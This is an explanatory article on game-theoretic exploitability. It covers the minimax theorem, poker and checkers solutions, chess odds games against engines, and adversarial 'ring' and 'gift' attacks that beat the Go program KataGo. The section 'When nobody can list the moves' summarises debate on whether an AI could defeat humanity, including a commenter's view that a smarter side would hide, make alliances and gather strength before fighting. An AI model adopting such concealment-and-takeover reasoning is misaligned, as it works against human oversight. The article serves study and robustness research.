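# Game-Theoretic Limits on Robust Strategies: When Even Superintelligent Agents Can Be Exploited

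## What it means for a strategy to be exploited

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others choose. One question it addresses is whether a participant can choose a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Whether greater intelligence would protect a superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than any human, from weaker rivals depends on the kind of game and on what each side can predict, compute and commit to. It also depends on which of at least five meanings "exploited" has. The claim that no strategy is immune to exploitation is true under some of these meanings and false under others.

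### Basic terms and three example games

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the result. It need not be money, and a player who tries to maximise it need not be selfish, because an agent's interests can include good things happening to others (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009, *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*). When the result depends partly on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

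A *strategy* is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation the game can reach. A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the others. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a *zero-sum* game, one side gains whatever the other loses, while in a *general-sum* game the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree.

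An agent whose outcome depends only on its own choices and on nature can look for the optimal strategy. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that the idea of an optimal strategy loses its meaning once there are other players, because the best choice then depends on what the others choose. Much of the difficulty about exploitation comes from this dependence.

Three small games show the different meanings of "exploited". In *matching pennies*, a zero-sum game, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

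| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the only equilibrium of this game both players choose heads half of the time, at random.

*Chicken* is a general-sum game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants to stand firm while the other yields, but if neither yields, both get their worst outcome. The payoffs here come from Clifton's (2020) *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems.

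| | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Stand firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two equilibria without randomness, where one driver yields and the other stands firm, and one mixed equilibrium. If one driver stands firm with probability q, the other earns −q on average by yielding and 1 − 11q by standing firm. These are equal when q is one tenth, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver stands firm one time in ten, and they crash on average once in a hundred games.

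In the *demand game*, two players divide 10 units by each naming a share, in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Both get what they named if the shares add up to 10 or less, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less.

### Five meanings of "exploited"

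The strictest meaning has to do with a floor under a player's earnings. A player's *security level*, also called its maximin value, is the most it can guarantee itself in expectation whatever the others do:

security level of player i = max over s_i of [ min over s_−i of u_i(s_i, s_−i) ]

Here s_i is the player's own strategy, which may be mixed, s_−i stands for the strategies of everyone else, and u_i is the player's expected payoff. The formula takes the lowest payoff the others could impose on each strategy, and then the highest of these payoffs. In this first meaning, a rival exploits a player by pushing its expected payoff *below its security level*. If the first player in matching pennies always shows heads, a rival who notices will show tails and take a point every round, while a player who tosses the coin fairly earns 0 on average against any rival. In Chicken the security level is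 −1, and a driver secures it by always yielding, since standing firm with any positive probability p lowers the worst case to −1 − 9p. In the demand game the security level is 0, because a rival who names 10 leaves nothing.

A player can rule out this kind of exploitation in any finite game by playing a maximin strategy, whether the other players are rational, malicious or erratic. Under this meaning, the claim that no strategy is immune is false. In two-player zero-sum games, exploitability measures how far a given strategy falls short of the maximin guarantee. The guarantee covers only the average payoff, so a player who tosses a fair coin can still lose ten rounds in a row. It also does not cover a rival who can foresee the action that the player's randomization will produce. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe the maximin strategy as the best choice for a player who must commit to a mixed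 strategy first, while the others observe the probabilities but not the resulting action. Finally, the guaranteed payoff can be very low. In the demand game it is 0, which every strategy guarantees.

In another sense, a strategy is exploited when it *misses the best response*, meaning that some other strategy would have earned more against the same opponent. A player's *regret* is the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed alternative would have earned in hindsight. Against a rival who always shows heads, the fair coin-tosser earns 0 a round on average, while always showing heads would have earned 1. Changing the mixture doesn't remove the problem. If the first player shows heads with probability p, it falls 2(1 − p) short against a rival who always shows heads and 2p short against one who always shows tails, and the larger shortfall is always at least 1.

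Only a *dominant* strategy, one that is best against every opponent, escapes regret altogether. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting is dominant because it is better for each player whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that dominant strategies are rare in games that nobody designed. For most games, therefore, the claim that no strategy is immune is true in this sense, but it is a rather mild claim because it means only that no single strategy is best against every opponent.

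Safety and low regret can require different moves. In one of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's examples, a player chooses between two rows. The top row yields 100 if the opponent goes left and slightly under 1 if the opponent goes right. The bottom row yields 2 and 1. A maximin player chooses the bottom row because its worst payoff is slightly higher, and gives up 98 whenever the opponent goes left.

A third meaning of being exploited is *earning less than the rival*. In Chicken, a driver who yields to a determined opponent gets −1 while the opponent gets 1. The driver is exploited in this sense but not in the two earlier ones, because yielding was the best response and gave the driver its full security level. A driver can avoid ever finishing behind by always standing firm, since the result is then either 1 against −1 or a crash that hurts both equally, but two such drivers will crash whenever they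 meet. In the demand game, naming 5 or more also guarantees never finishing behind. No strategy can guarantee this in a lopsided game, where the rival gets a higher payoff whatever either player does.

Comparing players' payoffs also requires a common unit. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a thousand doesn't change how that player should act, so game theory alone provides no way to convert one player's payoffs into another's. A player can clearly earn less than a rival in money, points or territory, but comparing how much each side values an outcome requires a further assumption.

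A fourth meaning judges exploitation against a fair outcome instead of the rival's earnings. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's source code. Each agent gets 12 if both cooperate in every round and 8 if both always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided that the other cooperates in all four, which would give the other agent 9 and itself 14. Accepting is better than getting 8 from mutual defection, but an agent known to accept will get no better offer from anyone who can read its code. Yudkowsky therefore calls an agent exploitable, relative to a given fair bargain, if it accepts an outcome in which it does worse than the fair result while its opponent does better.

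If 5 and 5 is the fair result in the demand game, a player who names 1 because the rival is sure to name 9 makes the best response and earns more than its security level of 0, but *accepts less than a fair share*. A player who always names 5 avoids this, because it either gets its 5 or both sides get nothing. Immunity is again possible, but the player loses every deal with a rival who insists on more. This definition does not settle what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a fair point and calls that assumption "magical", and two players who sincerely put the point at different places can each regard the other as the exploiter. Bargaining policies concern how a player might refuse unfair shares without losing every such deal.

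The last meaning comes from decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose. Here exploitation means *accepting trades that together guarantee a loss*. *Summary*, Harris's digest of work by the philosopher Adam Bales, describes an agent that will pay a dollar to swap an apple for an orange and another dollar to swap back. After two trades it has the same apple and two dollars less. Economists and philosophers call such a series a *money pump*. A bystander to a game can be exploited in the same way. At matching pennies, a bystander might pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the coins match and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if they differ. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so whoever sells both for 1.20 makes 0.20 whatever the players do.

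A consistent agent judges all its options with one fixed set of probabilities and one fixed scale of value. Each trade it willingly makes therefore leaves it no worse off in its own estimate, and a series of such trades cannot add up to a certain loss. So an agent can, at least in principle, be immune to exploitation in this sense too. A well-known argument about advanced AI starts from this fact.

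### Why avoiding sure losses is not enough

One argument holds that sufficiently advanced AI will avoid sure losses and must therefore behave as if it maximised *expected utility*. Utility measures how desirable an agent finds an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes across the possible states of the world, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state is. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky, sets out its premises, and concludes that it fails.

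The mathematical core is a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as though it were maximising expected utility. Bales uses four:

- completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C;
- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough;
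- independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with some third prospect.

Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that a theorem of this kind contains nothing about exploitation. The connection between the axioms and exploitation has to come from money-pump arguments, which are meant to show that an agent who breaks an axiom will accept a losing series of trades. Philosophers usually conclude that rationality requires the axiom, whereas writers on AI safety conclude that advanced systems will in fact obey it.

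Bales reconstructs the argument as needing three premises and rejects all of them: that a money-pump argument supports each axiom, that advanced AI will avoid money pumps, and that learning an AI maximises expected utility helps predict what it will do.

The first fails for continuity, because nobody has produced a money pump for it. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of some dreaded outcome, and the same for a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on without end. This doesn't guarantee a loss, though it may look odd. The continuity objection is the easiest to answer, since some formal models of choice don't require continuity, but they constrain behaviour less. Thornley doubts that the case for completeness works for artificial agents either, while Bales suspects that it does.

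Bales offers some suggestive cases against the second premise. Company boards work under heavy commercial pressure and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Of three members, two may prefer X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. Presumably this does them little harm, or the benefits of voting outweigh it. More systematically, Bales compares the harm done by flaws in an agent's preferences with the effort of removing them. A flaw does harm only if someone knows of it, wants to use it and is able to. Removing every flaw takes effort that could have gone into other abilities, and following expected utility theory exactly, over a detailed picture of the world, is computationally intractable. Bales does accept a weaker conclusion, that the pressure to make AI capable will push it towards consistency, especially in situations it meets often or where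 exploitation is a serious danger.

The third premise fails because expected utility theory alone can fit any behaviour. Suppose someone pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. If they value a banana most at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, these trades only look like a money pump. Because utilities can vary in this way, calling an agent an expected utility maximiser predicts nothing about its behaviour until we specify what it wants.

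Bales's most important observation for the safety of strategies is that an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom gains only narrow protection. In ordinary life, people rarely exploit others through money pumps. They use threats, economic power, false information or better knowledge of a market, and the agent remains vulnerable to all of these.

In Chicken, a driver with consistent preferences can be exploited without being money-pumped. Given the payoffs above, the driver should yield whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will stand firm is above one in ten. A rival who convinces it of that, for instance by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car, as in Clifton's illustration, gets 1 and leaves the driver with −1. If this happens a hundred times, the driver loses 100 points, but this is not a money pump, because each time its only alternative was a crash at −10. The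 driver's consistency even helps the rival, who can calculate exactly how much persuasion is needed.

Requiring all the players to be consistent together does not change this. Nau and McCardle's *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* extends the ban on sure losses from single agents to whole games. The result is *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal recommends a move to each player and no one gains by departing from the recommendation. Nau's *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games* describes this as a looser condition than Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, including the one in Chicken where the same driver always gives way.

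More intelligence does not obviously help that driver either. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) separates problems of dealing with nature, where agents agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, where each agent insists on a different outcome. Greater capability should help with the first kind, but in bargaining the obstacle is another agent, which may also be growing more capable. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict but sees no guarantee of it, and adds that an agent that accepts an extreme demand to keep the peace is being exploited.

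## Two-player zero-sum games, where a safe strategy exists

Players have no reason to bargain when one side gains exactly what the other loses, because there is no surplus to divide and neither can threaten a result that would hurt both. In such games, the payoff a player can guarantee, its security level, is also the most it can expect to earn from a competent opponent. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 for all two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies.

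### The minimax theorem

Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when it uses the mixed strategy x and its opponent uses y. The opponent gets −u(x, y). The first player's security level is max_x min_y u(x, y). If the opponent must reveal its mixture first, the first player can get min_y max_x u(x, y). This is never lower than the security level, because seeing the opponent's mixture cannot hurt the first player.

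Without randomness there may be a gap between the two. In ordinary matching pennies, the player who wants the coins to match gets −1 if it must show its coin first and 1 if it sees the other's coin first. Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* is that mixed strategies close this gap completely:

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The number v is the *value* of the game. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second player has one that limits any opponent to at most v on average.

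One proof of this uses regret. Suppose the two sides play the game repeatedly, and each adjusts its mixture so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. (There are procedures that achieve this against any opponent.) Let w be the first player's average payoff. Since the first player has almost no regret, w cannot be much less than what the best fixed reply to the opponent's average mixture would have earned, which is at least min max. Since the opponent also has almost no regret, w cannot be much more than what the first player's average mixture earns against its worst opponent, which is at most max min. So min max can exceed max min only by an error that vanishes as play goes on. Since max min is never larger than min max, the two are equal.

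With the value as a baseline, exploitability has an exact formula:

exploitability of x = v − min_y u(x, y)

For the second player, who wants u to be low, the exploitability of y is max_x u(x, y) − v. A strategy is safe when its exploitability is zero. If the players alternate seats, any seat advantage cancels out and a safe player at least breaks even on average. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales call this the "unbeatability" property in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018).

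### An uneven game of matching pennies

Suppose the row player gets 3 when both coins show heads, 1 when both show tails, and −2 when they differ. The column player gets the opposite.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3 | −2 |
| **Tails** | −2 | 1 |

The game favours the column player, even though its four payoffs add up to zero. If the row player shows heads with probability p, it earns an average of 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against heads and −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p against tails. Raising p increases the first figure and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. That happens at p = 3/8, where both are −1/8.

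The same calculation for the column player also gives heads 3/8 of the time. Against that mixture, the row player earns an average of −1/8 per round whether it shows heads or tails, so any pattern of the two earns the same. The value of the game is therefore −1/8. However intelligent the row player is, it loses an average of 1/8 of a point per round to this simple rule, as long as it cannot predict the column player's random choices. After 10,000 rounds, its expected loss is 1,250 points, and the actual loss will rarely differ from that by more than 500.

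Other strategies do worse in the worst case. A row player who always shows heads gets −2 from an opponent who always shows tails, so that strategy's exploitability is −1/8 − (−2) = 15/8. Flipping a fair coin, which is the safe strategy in ordinary matching pennies, can lose an average of half a point per round here, so its exploitability is −1/8 − (−1/2) = 3/8.

A weak player that knows the safe strategy and can carry it out will average at least the value of the game, however intelligent its opponent. If the value is negative for a player, even a superintelligent one, that player cannot win on average while its opponent plays safely. It may still win if the opponent plays some other way. For example, if the column player tosses an even coin, the row player can earn an average of half a point a round by always showing heads, even though the game favors the column player.

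### Solved games

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or checkers, both players can see everything that has happened so far. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that finite two-player zero-sum games of this kind are solvable, and a safe strategy in them needs no randomness. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies.

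People can know that a safe strategy exists without knowing what it is. A game is "ultra-weakly solved" when its value from the starting position is known, and "weakly solved" when there is also a known strategy for each side that secures that value with reasonable computing resources. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers in 2007 and found that either side can force a draw, so anyone who follows their solution cannot lose at checkers, even to a superintelligence. Nobody has a comparable solution for chess, so chess players cannot yet use the safe strategy that the theorem proves exists.

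Poker is harder to solve because players can't see each other's cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch et al., 2017) describes a nearly safe strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a game with about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The program, Cepheus, learned the strategy through the kind of regret-reducing self-play that the proof above relies on. At each decision point, the algorithm kept a running total of how much better each action would have done and chose among the actions with positive totals in proportion to their size. After 68.5 days on a cluster of computers, the strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the unit of stakes.

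To show how small this is, Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect exploiter who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those roughly 61 million hands, Cepheus would still have a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead. The calculation also put the value of the game at between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the dealer's favour. So when Cepheus deals, its opponent loses at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, however well it plays.

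A player can do well against other players and still be highly exploitable. Earlier poker programs beat one another by tiny margins, yet their exploitability varied widely. Hyperborean 2009 lost only 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per game to Cepheus, less than its 2008 predecessor did, but a best response would have won 440.8 from it, compared with 266.8 from the predecessor. Cepheus therefore won less than a twentieth of what a best response would have won from Hyperborean 2009, which shows how much safe play can forgo. Human amateurs have found similar hidden weaknesses in superhuman Go programs.

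### Lost positions and chess at odds

Erik Hoel applies the idea of a lost position to AI in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel supposes a machine a hundred times smarter than any human at every kind of problem humans work on. At chess from the normal starting position, the best human could hope for a draw at most. But if the machine has only its king and pawns, Hoel writes, an unpractised amateur could easily beat it, because the machine has no winning line to find. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, Hoel thinks great human players could probably win consistently if the machine started 30 seconds late, since thinking a hundred times faster wouldn't make its side of the game run any faster.

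Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat all of humanity. This is like starting StarCraft with a single worker on a map already covered by the opponent's bases. Hoel argues that the clever side does worse in more complex games, because small prediction errors grow and numbers and resources matter more.

The argument about lost positions is sound and the theorem supports it, but experiments are needed to show how large the handicap must be. Chess offers a good deal of evidence because players have long evened up mismatches by playing at *odds*, where the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing odds games against Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human. titotal estimated their own strength at about 1,100 on the rating scale of FIDE, the international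 chess federation, where a grandmaster is typically above 2,500. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about 90 per cent of the games, mostly by trading off pieces until the extra queen decided the game. When Stockfish lacked two bishops, the results were about even. When it lacked a rook, titotal lost some 20 games before getting a draw, needed about 30 more for a first win, and estimated an overall win rate of roughly 2 per cent.

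titotal concludes that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can overcome. Readers who discussed *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* on the forum LessWrong objected to the choice of opponent. Stockfish looks for the best move against perfect replies, and when it is a queen down that is a poor way to beat a person. In a position that is lost against correct play, every strategy has the same guaranteed result, a loss, so every strategy has exploitability zero. Safety then provides no reason to prefer one move over another. A program can set traps that a perfect opponent would refute, and it gives up nothing that it could have guaranteed.

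Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, are built to do this. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the project began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker, and volunteers later trained separate neural networks for particular handicaps, which were much stronger. In examples from *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, though the retreat is objectively worse, and aims for unusual pawn structures that human players have little experience with.

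In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, recounts three odds matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Two later reports from Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), cover a wider range of opponents. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the game and two extra seconds for each move.

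| Leela's handicap | Human side | Human's time | Result for Leela | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | Club players to international masters, average rating 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
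| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn match | Kaufman |
| Queen for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

Nobody has proved that a side missing a rook is lost against perfect play, but strong players regard it as obvious. The humans in the table mostly had winning positions and failed to win them. In the Jerusalem event, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. According to Leela Chess Zero's report, the program keeps the position complicated and gradually reduces its deficit until one serious mistake by its opponent makes the game close.

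By the same report's estimate, people play rook-odds games about 600 rating points better with 90 minutes to think than with three. With 90 minutes, the break-even rating was about 2,400 for rook odds (international master level) and 2,600 for knight odds (strong grandmaster level). A handicap is also worth more to a stronger player. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon blunder a piece anyway.

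Hoel is right that some handicaps are decisive, and Xiong's win at queen for knight against a program built for odds play is an example. But the weaker side needs an advantage large enough to survive its own mistakes, so Hoel's claim that "small asymmetries" are enough for a normal human to beat a superintelligence is clearly wrong in chess. Most of the world's best players cannot reliably convert an extra rook at blitz speed. Present programs also may not be the strongest possible, since nobody knows how close Leela comes to the best possible play against humans.

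### When nobody can list the moves

The theorem depends on a fixed list of legal moves, which chess has and most real conflicts lack. *Rich domain*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a domain as rich relative to our own intelligence if we cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. The entry's spectrum runs from tic-tac-toe and chess as purely logical games to the internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe played in the real world is further along this spectrum than Go as a purely logical game, because the players can do things that are not moves in the game. In Arbital's example, a program turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

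A safe strategy's guarantee can fail if the opponent has a move that the game's description left out. Suppose the row player in the uneven pennies game discovers a third option that pays it 1 against heads and 0 against tails. If the column player keeps to its old safe mixture, showing heads 3/8 of the time, this option earns the row player 3/8 a round on average, and the column player loses a game it was previously guaranteed to win on average. The new value of the game is 1/4 in the row player's favour. The column player could limit its loss to that amount by showing heads only a quarter of the time, but it can't make this change if it doesn't know that the third option exists.

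This weakens Hoel's argument, which needs a bound on everything the smarter side might do. One reply to Hoel's essay is that an agent need not predict a chaotic system to control it, and need not know next week's weather if its plan works in any weather. Another is that humanity might hand its decisions over to AI, which would put humans in the lost position. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that a smarter side with fewer resources would hide, make alliances and gather strength instead of fighting at once, so a scenario that begins with open war already assumes the smarter side has played badly.

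However, an unlimited list of moves may not include a good one. titotal accepts that secrecy, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent party, but notes that an AI discovered early might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity, and that intelligence is little help against a missile already heading for its servers. The chess results can't settle whether such an AI could win, but they do show that resources alone are weak protection if their owner makes mistakes, and a conflict with unknown moves gives the less intelligent side more room for mistakes. Neither side can compute the value of such a conflict, so a claim that one of them cannot win rests on judgement about the physical world, not on the minimax theorem.

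### A third player, or partly shared interests

Even with a complete list of moves, the guarantee requires exactly two players with opposed interests. In one three-player game, each player shows heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1, and nobody pays if all three match. The payoffs always sum to zero. Everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, since each player then earns 0 on average and cannot gain by changing strategy alone.

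Two of the players can secretly agree to show the same face, chosen by a coin toss that the third cannot see. Whatever the third player shows, it is the odd one out half of the time and loses 2, so it loses 1 a round on average while the other two gain a half each. Its security level is therefore −1, below the 0 that it earns in equilibrium. A player who keeps tossing a fair coin loses just as much to two others who always show heads, even without an agreement between them, but in that case it could stop the losses by showing heads too.

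In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium payoff equals the security level. Each equilibrium strategy therefore secures that payoff by itself, so the strategies are interchangeable and it doesn't matter which one the opponent has chosen. Ganzfried and colleagues use a game called Battle of the Sexes to show how this fails when the players' interests are mixed. A wife and husband each choose opera or football. If both choose opera, she gets 3 and he gets 2. If both choose football, she gets 2 and he gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

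In Battle of the Sexes, both choosing opera is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing football. If she follows the first and he follows the second, both get 0, the worst result in the game, although each has played an equilibrium strategy. The same happens in the demand game when one player names 9 and the other 5. Battle of the Sexes also has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses their favourite three fifths of the time and gets 1.2 on average. But if he always goes to football, she averages only 0.8 with her equilibrium mixture. Her safe strategy is instead to choose opera two fifths of the time, which guarantees her an average of 1.2 whatever he does.

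The zero-sum property does not help once a game has three players. Ganzfried and colleagues point out that any two-player game with mixed interests becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. Adding the dummy doesn't change the original players' payoffs, so the mismatched couple would still get nothing.

An equilibrium strategy may still do well without the guarantee. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one in three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified game with a four-card deck and one round of betting. The game has infinitely many equilibria, so they used one that earlier work had identified as more robust than the others. It earned more than any of the ten programs that students had written for a class project, though only about a tenth more than the best one. This is decent evidence that equilibrium play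 can work against a variety of opponents, but the experiment did not include two opponents designed to work together against it.

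## Why superhuman game programs still lose to weaker opponents

Go, like chess, is a two-player zero-sum game in which nothing is hidden, so it has a safe strategy. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White usually gets extra points for moving second, including a half point that rules out draws, so one colour can force a win, but nobody knows which one or how. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for the kind of calculation that solved checkers.

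The strongest Go programs beat the best humans, but they may not have found the safe strategy. Like the early poker programs, they may do well against ordinary opponents and still be highly exploitable. Go is too large a game for exploitability to be measured exactly, but researchers can put a lower bound on it by training an opponent solely to beat one program.

### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then explores likely continuations. Search effort is measured in *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions the search looks at. KataGo learned through *self-play*, training on games between copies of itself.

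The attacking program, or adversary, had a similar design but trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see its weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass. The adversary began by playing at random and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against versions from early in KataGo's training and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

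The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Its training took 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. With a rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against this adversary.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious attack. The new adversary steers KataGo into building a ring-shaped chain of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than any human, the adversary won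 97.3 per cent. It still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits, and 72 per cent of another 50 at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search therefore helps KataGo, but takes impractically long.

If we count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the value of Go is 0 for players who take each colour equally often. A player who loses 97.3 per cent of such games averages about −0.95, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least about 0.95. The strongest public Go program would have beaten any human who played normally, but by this measure it was almost as exploitable as a player who resigns every game, whose exploitability is 1.

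People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

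For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong press report, KataGo had 20 seconds per move in the deciding game while Shin had five hours, and the two mostly contested territory without a fierce middle-game fight. The world's best human thus needed two extra stones in normal play, even with more time to think, whereas a weaker player using the ring attack could give an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

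The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. But calling it "weaker" can mislead, because finding the ring attack took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14 per cent of what KataGo's training took. The attacker also had a copy of KataGo to practise on. A large search found the weakness before the game, and a much weaker player could then exploit it with little effort.

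### Three attempts at a defence

It should be easier to build a program without such weaknesses in Go than in most domains, because Go programs play far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

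KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, started from positions containing rings. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary began winning again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues got similar results against networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training.

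They also found a new attack, which they called the "gift" attack. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones in a shape where KataGo could normally take one back. But the adversary sets up positions where the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo had trained with the rule against repetition, and its network even receives a marker for moves the rule forbids.

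For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary and partly against itself, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. It still lost to new ones, including one trained separately that had never played the intermediate versions.

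The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its assessment from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the top humans. The original adversary beat it in only 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, but a retrained adversary won most of its games at a much higher number of visits.

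| Defended program | Attack that got through | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
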